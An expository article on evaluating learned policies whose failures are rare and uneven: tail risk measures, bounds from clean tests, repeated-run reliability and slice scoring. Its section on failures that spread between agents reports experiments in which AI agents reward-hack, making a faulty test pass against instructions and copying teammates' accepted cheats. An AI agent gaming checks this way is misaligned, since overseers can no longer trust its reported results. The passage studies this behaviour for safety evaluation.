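# Evaluating Learned Policies Whose Failures Are Rare and Uneven

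## Average performance and rare failures

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. For example, an autopilot uses a policy to turn altitude and climb rate into a command, and a chatbot uses one to turn a prompt into a reply. Many policies today are neural networks trained over a great many trials until they score well on average, but a policy that does so can still occasionally fail very badly. Evaluating rare failures involves working out how to find them, measure how often they occur, and forecast them before the policy goes into use. The field draws on safety engineering, finance and the statistics of rare events.

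### Policies, tasks and losses

A task is the situation a policy starts from, such as a stretch of road or a prompt. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to end. The loss is a number that is higher the worse the episode went. Many papers instead use reward, which is the loss with its sign changed. A failure is an episode with an outcome defined beforehand as unacceptable, such as a crash, a fall, or a reply containing dangerous instructions. A distribution gives how likely each task is.

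*Policy Validation*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on automated decision-making, describes an encounter in which two aircraft approach head on and the policy chooses whether to advise a climb or a descent. The episode scores 1 if the aircraft collide, defined as coming within 50 metres of each other, and 0 otherwise. The average score over a stated mix of starting positions is the collision probability. Every failure rate is likewise the expected value of a yes-or-no outcome.

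Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind paper on testing simulated drivers and robots, write this with two ingredients. The tester can choose the task $x$. The tester can neither choose nor observe $Z$, which stands for all the chance events in the policy and its surroundings. If $c(x,Z)$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)],$$

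with $X$ drawn from the distribution of tasks. Because of $Z$, the same task can end well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Language models fit the same scheme. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define a language model as a policy that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over replies, so one prompt can draw a harmless answer and, on another run, a harmful one.

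A policy's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives and on what counts as a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the probability of catastrophe in terms of a model, a distribution of inputs and a detector that determines which outputs count as catastrophic.

### Why training can leave a rare failure in place

Training usually minimises expected loss, which weights the loss from each outcome by its probability. An event with probability $p$ and loss $L$ adds $pL$. A one-in-a-million failure with a loss of 1,000 therefore adds only 0.001, so reducing the loss on every ordinary episode by 0.002 lowers expected loss more than eliminating the failure does.

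Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that a second model, fitted to people's preferences, scores highly. Some also limit the expected harmfulness of the replies. Liu and colleagues point out that very safe replies can then offset harmful ones, which remain in the tail, the small share of cases with the worst outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes the same objection to Safe RLHF, a method that uses such a limit.

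A large penalty for failures does not solve this problem if testing is too short to observe them. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Any car that causes more than one such accident per 100 million miles then has a negative expected value, and its true average would be reason enough to keep it off the road. But the carmaker only has the average from its test drives. A car with twice the tolerable crash rate has a 98% chance of finishing a million test miles without a crash, and those results would not distinguish it from a perfect car. Ruling out such a rate takes 100 million miles or more.

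Training has the same sampling problem. In the usual algorithms, the model generates replies, and each update raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a bad reply gets no direct correction if it never appears in the sample. Its probability changes only as a side effect of changes to other replies. As the model improves, bad replies appear less often and so are corrected less often. After 300,000 training episodes, the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 would have contained roughly three falls to learn from.

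Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation on a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a small language model on the single prompt "This man is a", limited its replies to two tokens (words or pieces of words), and added up the probability of every reply containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this total quickly, then made little further progress. Their own method trains a second model to find low-scoring replies and directly lowers the probability of those replies. With this method, the total kept falling and reached a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so comparing averages would not have shown which model was safer. This test is much simpler than a deployed chatbot.

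### Two policies with the same average

Consider two policies that each run for 1,000 episodes. Policy A has a loss of 1 in every episode, while Policy B has a loss of 0 in 999 episodes and 1,000 in the remaining one.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| 99% quantile (value at risk) | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 1 | 100 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1,000 |

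The average leaves out how the loss is spread, which is the only difference between A and B.

The 99% quantile, known in finance as value at risk or VaR, is the smallest loss that at least 99% of episodes do not exceed. Since 99.9% of B's episodes lose nothing, B's value at risk is zero, and on this measure B is the better policy. It would stay at zero even if the one bad episode lost a billion. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that leaving out extreme losses makes a measure more stable when the data on them are poor, but warn that it also permits large uncontrolled risks, such as option positions with a very small chance of an extremely high loss. Bank regulators shared this concern, and the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall,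 another name for CVaR, in the rules on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. In 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% is ten episodes. A loses 1 in each of its worst ten, so its CVaR at this level is 1. B loses 1,000 in one and nothing in the other nine, so its CVaR is 100. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) starts from this calculation, the mean of a given percentage of the worst losses in a sample.

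A common shorter definition, the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, goes wrong here. All of B's losses are at or above zero, so it gives 1. Counting only the losses strictly above zero gives 1,000. The shorter definition works for losses that vary continuously, which is what Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assumed when they introduced their method for minimising CVaR. For losses that come in lumps, Sarykalin and colleagues give a weighted average of the value at risk and the mean loss beyond it. The weight on the value at risk is the part of the worst 1% that the losses beyond it leave unfilled:

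$$\lambda = \frac{0.999 - 0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 0.9, \qquad \text{CVaR} = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100.$$

An equivalent form, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) recommends for learning because it needs no continuity, finds the threshold $t$ that minimises

$$t + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - t,\, 0)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $a$ the tail fraction. For policy B and $a = 0.01$ the minimum lies at $t = 0$ and equals 100 again.

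CVaR depends heavily on the chosen fraction. B's CVaR is 10 over the worst tenth of episodes, 100 over the worst hundredth and 1,000 over the worst thousandth. As the fraction shrinks from one towards zero, the measure moves from the average loss to the maximum. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single fraction suits every use. A small one suits medical advice, but in creative writing it can make a model so cautious that it is less helpful. CVaR also doesn't reflect outcomes better than its cut-off, or how losses are distributed beyond it. Over the worst hundredth of B's episodes, ten losses of 100 would give the same figure as one of 1,000. Estimates of CVaR are also unreliable when failures are rare. If B's true chance of a bad episode is one in 1,000, a fresh run of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the estimated CVaR zero. When every failure is equally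 bad, CVaR adds little to the failure rate. With losses of only 0 or 1 and a failure rate under 1%, the worst-1% CVaR is the failure rate times 100.

The maximum loss is the same whether a loss of 1,000 occurs once in a thousand episodes or once in a billion. The maximum observed in a test may also be lower than the worst loss the policy can produce.

Whether B is worse than A depends on the loss scale. If losing 1,000 at once is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing 1, and losses simply add up, someone running either policy for a long time has no reason to prefer A. Tail measures are useful because loss scales are rarely that accurate and because later successes cannot make up for some losses. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, call expected performance a weak guide in high-stakes settings because improbable conditions can dominate the cost to society. Their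 criticism is fair when applied to the averages people actually have, although an expectation computed from the true costs and probabilities would already include those conditions.

Even research concerned with rare, severe failures can use averages that hide them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a dozen measures. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good results on other measures cannot hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score itself has the same problem seen with policies A and B, because an agent with a mild breach on 4% of tasks and an agent with a grave one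 on 1% both score 0.99.

### Small rates and many uses

Value at risk can also jump when losses are summed over more episodes. If B has a one-in-1,000 chance of its bad outcome in each episode, independently of the others, its total loss over ten episodes has a 99% value at risk of zero. Over eleven episodes the value at risk is 1,000, because the chance of at least one bad episode is then just over 1%.

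The arithmetic behind this is short. If each use fails with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent uses all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a policy fails independently on each use with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. The chance rises to 95% for three million uses and to more than 99% for five million. Zhao and colleagues note that a deployed language model may answer billions of queries. At this failure rate, a billion queries would produce a thousand failures on average.

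The formula assumes that uses are independent, but they often aren't when they all run copies of one policy. In the extreme case, a million users ask the same randomly drawn question of a model that always answers a given question in the same way. Either every use fails or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is one in a million, the same as for a single use. The expected number of failures is still one, as it would be if the uses were independent, but failures are less likely to occur at all and far more numerous when they do.

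### Where the failures fall

A single failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. They can be spread unevenly across tasks, repeated runs of one task, groups of people, and time.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Their consistency measure distinguishes the two by running each task several times, taking the success rate $\hat p$ on that task, and averaging $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over the tasks. For example, an agent that always fails on a tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest is 90% accurate and scores 1. An agent that succeeds on nine runs in ten of every task is also 90% accurate but scores 0.64. Retrying a failed task is useless with the first agent, though its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Retrying usually works with the second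 agent, but it can fail on any task.

The same distinction affects tail measures. Liu and colleagues build on a risk-averse objective that averages the worst fraction of replies to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. Suppose policy B loses 1,000 at random on one run in a thousand of every task. The worst 1% of runs then averages a loss of 100 on each task, and 100 overall. If B instead loses 1,000 on every run of one task in a thousand and nothing on any other, the tail average is 1,000 on that task and zero elsewhere, or 1 overall, the same as policy A. Pooling all the runs before taking the worst 1% gives 100 in both cases.

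Failures tied to certain tasks often have an identifiable cause. In the aircraft example, a simple rule that ignores vertical speed carries far more risk than the optimal policy, particularly when the aircraft is climbing and the intruder is below. Dai and colleagues cite a recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could lead Waymo's driverless cars to pass stopped school buses. Few miles of driving include a stopped school bus, so a fault of this kind barely raises the failure rate per mile.

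An average can also hide differences between people. A voice assistant that fails on 1% of all requests may fail on 0.5% of requests from 90% of its users and 5.5% of requests from the other 10%. Evaluators can see this difference only if they score each slice (a subset that shares some feature) separately.

Failures cluster in time when the conditions that cause them do. Dai and colleagues list surges in demand, disruptions that arrive together and sensors that degrade as examples of such conditions. If use is steady, a failure rate of one in a million over a year could mean a rate of 52 in a million during one week and zero in the other 51. A test in any of those 51 weeks would have found no failures.

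## What a test with few or no failures shows

A policy that never fails during a test has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. A test without failures can only rule out rates that would probably have produced at least one failure, and running more trials rules out lower rates.

### The rule of three

As with repeated uses, a policy with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

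$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, or about 3, which gives the rule of three its name. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. The probability that the true rate is below one in 1,000 also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

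Medical researchers have long used such bounds for complications that no patient in a trial has had. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of chatbots. A model that gives no harmful reply to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, could still reply harmfully to as many as 1 in 174 such prompts.

A few failures raise the bound, though not in proportion to their number:

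| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 10 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 180 |

How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on the harm rates they are comparing. Kaur considers a tester who thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be one value or half that value. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean replies reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces it only to 43%. One harmful reply among the 520 would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of the higher rate to 61%. So a benchmark of this size is useful for common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones.

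Human drivers on American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish before release that the cars were safe enough.

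Waymo has now driven roughly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but these miles come from a taxi service already open to the public, so they amount to monitoring after release. Zero deaths over that distance would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in the RAND report. One death would raise the bound to 1.75.

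Even the number of failures depends on how failure is defined. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), from the news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. This counts as a failure if the definition includes every fatal crash involving the Waymo car, but perhaps not if it includes only crashes the Waymo car caused. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

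### Measuring a rate takes more tests than bounding it

The usual estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. Each test contributes a 0 or a 1 with variance $p(1-p)$, so the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or $100/p$ tests. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million tests, whereas 3 million tests without a failure would be enough to rule out a higher failure rate. For the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, a 10% error would take 11 million episodes.

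These figures treat 10% as one standard error, so about a third of such estimates would be off by more than 10%. Kalra and Paddock ask for an estimate within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, which requires almost the same number of failures, $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$. At the human death rate, observing 96 deaths takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even more miles. If their true death rate per mile were 20% lower than the human rate, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

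The same arithmetic applies to language models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) study how often a model continues a passage from its training data almost word for word. They calculate that a tester needs about 300 samples ($3/p$) to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with a probability of 1%, and about 100,000 ($100/p$) to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably. Their method searches for the model's most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that match the passage. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples. The result is a lower bound, so it can prove that a risk is large but not that it is small. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed in a different way, by making failures common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change.

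### Repeated and related tests

In all these formulas, $n$ counts independent draws from the situations of interest. Suppose a tester runs a robot 100 times in each of 30 scenarios and sees no failures. If these runs were 3,000 independent tests, they would give a bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the scenario alone determines whether the robot fails, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%. The robot might fail every time in a 31st scenario. The repeats do give a bound of about 3% on the rate of random failures within any one of the 30 scenarios.

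Most tests lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard correction from survey statistics replaces $n$ with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With $\rho = 0.1$, the robot's 3,000 runs are worth about 275 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 90. Unfortunately, a clean test provides no estimate of $\rho$, because it contains no failures to compare. The tester has to get it from somewhere else.

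*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares 20 runs of each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, using different random seeds and sampling settings. A single run agreed with the majority verdict on its prompt 92.5% of the time, so testing a new prompt will usually add more information than rerunning an old one. Repeated runs are still useful for finding rare failures, since a model that usually refuses a prompt may comply in one run.

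What counts as one test can change the bound even when the data stay the same. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, found no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Dividing the same results into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its safety claim on the 20 components and makes no claim about kinds of component missing from the test.

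Published results often leave this choice unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted the tasks on which the model succeeded at least once in up to 30 attempts. Neither number can be used directly in the rule of three as a count of independent tests. If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the tester has evidence about ten tasks, though better evidence about each than one attempt would give. The paper's audit took one qualifying document per developer, so it can't show how common the practice is.

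### Grader error

In large tests, the grader that decides whether each episode was a failure is usually a program or another language model. Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, and its grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags one good episode in 1,000. A million episodes then produce 10 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the flags are false and the flagged rate is roughly 100 times the true failure rate.

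Subtracting the expected false alarms would work only if the tester knew the false-alarm rate very precisely, because an error of 1% in that rate would be as large as the failure rate itself. By the formula for relative error, measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% takes 10,000 false alarms, or about 10 million episodes that the tester already knows to be good. Having people check the 1,010 flags takes much less work.

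Checking the episodes that the grader flags does not reveal the failures it misses. If the grader catches only a share $s$ of all failures, a clean test of $n$ episodes bounds the rate of *detectable* failures at $3/n$ and the rate of all failures at $3/(sn)$. For example, if the grader misses half of all failures, a clean test of 3,000 episodes bounds the overall failure rate at one in 500. To estimate $s$, the tester can give the grader known failures or have people read some of the episodes it passed.

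A grader can also be consistent but use a definition of failure that doesn't suit the comparison. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, which counts borderline replies as harmful, gives the same model a higher failure rate. Operators of driverless cars report even trivial bumps to the US regulator, while human drivers often don't report them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a reasonable person to have told the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made the cars look far worse than they were.

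### Failures that spread between agents

Tests can also be dependent because one failure causes another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which the expected answer in one test was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

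Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a single accepted cheat to the file, the rate rose from 44% to 96% for the main model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a third model. The wording of the instructions seems to account for much of the gap between the 44% and the 7% for lone agents. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat.

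Catching the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw its six neighbours' previous code, with nothing to show whether that code had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that difference may arise because some problems were easy for every agent to cheat on, so the experiments that controlled what agents saw are better evidence of copying.

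The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Only 78% of the automatic detector's flags were correct in the first experiment, but after a revision at least 99.4% were correct in the next six. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

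None of Vaid's failure rates is low, but the results matter for rare failures because tests of single agents measure how often a failure starts, but not how far it spreads. If each failure causes $r$ more on average, and $r$ is below 1, one original failure leads to an average of $1/(1-r)$ failures in total. At $r = 0.9$, that is ten. If $r$ is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the system. Testing whole teams would capture this, but each team then counts as only one independent test. Vaid's networks therefore provide only 12 results on how often one cheat turns into an outbreak, however many agents they contain.

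### Estimating CVaR from limited runs

Every episode contributes equally to an average loss, but CVaR depends mainly on the worst ones. Of 10,000 episodes, only 100 fall in the worst 1%. The tester must also estimate where that worst 1% begins. For losses that vary continuously, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\max(L-t,\,0)\big)}{a^2 n},$$

where $t$ is the value at risk and $a$ the tail fraction. The $a^2$ in the denominator makes small fractions expensive. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{n}$, while that of the worst-1% CVaR is about $14/\sqrt{n}$, so the same absolute accuracy takes about 200 times as many episodes. The CVaR is itself larger, at 5.6, but the same *relative* accuracy still takes six times as many.

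*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less sampling when a tester can restart the simulator or workflow from any chosen state. Most complete runs never reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes. The method first runs a small pilot that samples what happens next from every combination of state and action, and fits a provisional model to the results. Working backwards from the final step, it uses this model to calculate the distribution of total scores and the cut-off for the worst cases. It then calculates how much each pilot observation would shift the CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of these shifts for a state-action combination $g$ is its tail influence, $\sigma_g$.

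With $n_g$ new samples from each combination, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately $\sum_g \sigma_g^2/n_g$. For a fixed budget, this error is smallest when the number of samples from each combination is proportional to its influence $\sigma_g$. For two combinations with influences of 1 and 3 and a budget of 400 samples, an even split gives an error of 0.05, while a split of 100 and 300 gives 0.04. The gain is larger when there are many combinations and only a few have much influence. The method also spreads a small share of the samples evenly, in case the pilot estimates were wrong.

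In CliffWalking, a simple simulation of an agent walking along a cliff edge, this reduced the mean squared error by 41% compared with sampling states according to how often the policy visits them, and by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length. But if the pilot misses a rare outcome, the method takes too few samples from the state where it can occur. In tests where language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the method did worse than sampling all states equally for two of the six models at the largest budget. A more cautious version, which averages the tail-based shares with shares based on visits, had less than a tenth of the error of equal sampling for all six.

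Bourigault and colleagues also prove that a tail-specific method is unnecessary when imperfect scores are rarer than the tail fraction, because CVaR is then a fixed multiple of the average loss. Policy B, whose worst-1% CVaR was 100 times its average loss, is an example. In tests on financial questions where errors were this rare, sampling for the average worked as well as the tail-specific method or better. The tail-specific method is therefore most useful for tails that mix moderate and severe outcomes, and offers little advantage for a single kind of very rare failure.

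The discussion so far assumes a fixed policy. A company that retrains its policy many times also faces the risk of an unlucky training sample. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that sets its orders from last year's sales. After a slow year, it orders too little and runs out of stock in an ordinary week.

This risk can raise CVaR even if training always picks one of the best available actions. In one of their examples, a safe action always loses 1, while a risky action loses 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Over the worst half of cases, both have a CVaR of 1. Now suppose the training rule looks at one past outcome and chooses the safe action if the risky one would have lost 2, and the risky action if not. Across many retrainings, the loss is 2 in 3/16 of cases, 1 in 4/16 and 0 in 9/16. The worst half consists of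 all the 2s, all the 1s and 1/16 of zeros, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{16}\times 2+\tfrac{4}{16}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 0}{\tfrac12} = \frac54.$$

The extra quarter appears because the bad cases from different retrainings end up in one common tail. Averages don't have this effect, because the average loss over all retrainings is the average of the policies' average losses. In the paper's numerical examples, this extra risk made up 74% to 97% of the gap between the trained policy's CVaR and the best possible CVaR with full knowledge of the distribution. The extra risk matters to someone judging a training procedure that will run repeatedly, but someone deciding whether to release one finished policy can ignore it because the training sample is already fixed. The decision in every example is a single number, such as an order quantity, so the percentages could be very different for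 a neural network.

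## Failures that cluster in certain tasks, groups and situations

As before, two policies each pass 90% of their runs. Policy R fails at random, while Policy S always fails on the same tenth of tasks. If we draw one task at random and run it eight times, Policy R passes all eight runs with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. Policy S passes all eight with probability 90%, because it fails only if the task is one of its bad ones.

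| Outcome | Policy R | Policy S |
|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 90% | 90% |
| Eight runs of one task all pass | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight runs of one task passes | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight runs, each of a new task, all pass | 43% | 43% |

The two policies differ only when tasks repeat.

### Passing the same task every time

The probability that a policy passes a randomly drawn task on all of $k$ independent runs is known as pass^k. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for AI agents. If $p_x$ is the success rate on task $x$, then

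$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x^{\,k}\big].$$

The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs passes. It suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep one that works. pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs pass, is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds, because every run changes somebody's account.

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same rate and highest when each task either always passes or always fails. Most agents lie between these extremes. An agent that always passes half its tasks and passes each of the others 80% of the time averages 90%, and its pass^8 is 58%.

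To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

*AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on testing agents in simulations, gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. The paper presents this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which is too pessimistic. If the true success rate is 80%, eight runs all pass 17% of the time. The estimate averages 17% over repeated tests, but any one set of ten runs can put it anywhere from 0 to 100%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power is no better, because the result averages 29%. Testers therefore need many tasks to get a reliable estimate. If the eight users bring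 different tasks, the relevant figure is the average success rate to the eighth power, as in the last row of the table.

Recent agents show both random and repeated failures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the databases, so an agent that announced success after changing the wrong record still failed. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs and passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If it had failed at random at the same rate on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures must fall mostly on certain tasks.

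Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, passed 51.7% of runs. It passed 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its results were mixed on 78%. Its average success rate is 15 points below Claude Opus 5's, but its pass^20 is 37 points below. Retrying would help Qwen more often than Claude Opus 5, provided someone notices the failure and can undo the failed run's changes to the database.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar split when it ran benchmark tasks five times each. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Compared with the runs already on record, successes tended to score worse when repeated, and failures tended to score better. These changes cancelled out in the average, which moved by 0.03 or less for every model, so a stable average is poor evidence that results for individual tasks are stable.

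The type of task can affect reliability more than the choice of agent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks in three tiers, labelled go, divert and stop. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 0.111. Results on the other tiers varied by agent. For example, GPT-6 Astra was steady on the stop tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on them but steadier on the go tasks.

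*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none. If an agent solves a task on some runs, it already has the ability, but it may need further training for tasks it never solves. The paper also compares two versions of an agent task by task. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged, but users who rely on the broken tasks will notice.

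### Scoring by slice

Repeated runs reveal which tasks fail, but not what those tasks have in common. For that, testers score slices, such as one type of customer or one kind of weather. If slice $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of all tasks and has failure rate $p_s$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s.$$

When $w_s$ is small, $p_s$ can be very large and still have little effect on the overall rate. A change in the mix of tasks also changes the overall rate, even if the policy stays the same. A later section covers this problem.

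Li and colleagues' tasks came from five lines of business. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of runs in retail and 8% in car insurance, so its average of 32% is far from its pass rate in either. The model that scores best can also differ between lines of business. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level overall, at 66.5% and 65.4%, but on travel bookings GPT-5.4 passed 68% of runs and Claude Opus 5 only 50%. A travel company that chose by overall score would have picked Claude Opus 5, the weaker of the two on travel bookings.

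Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group scores lowest. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), where they trained a network to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The network was right on 95% of all photographs but on only 41% of those showing blond men. Blond men made up less than 1% of the photographs, so their errors lowered the average by only about half a point. Training that minimised the loss of the worst group, combined with strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data, raised accuracy for blond men to about 87% and lowered average accuracy by a point or two.

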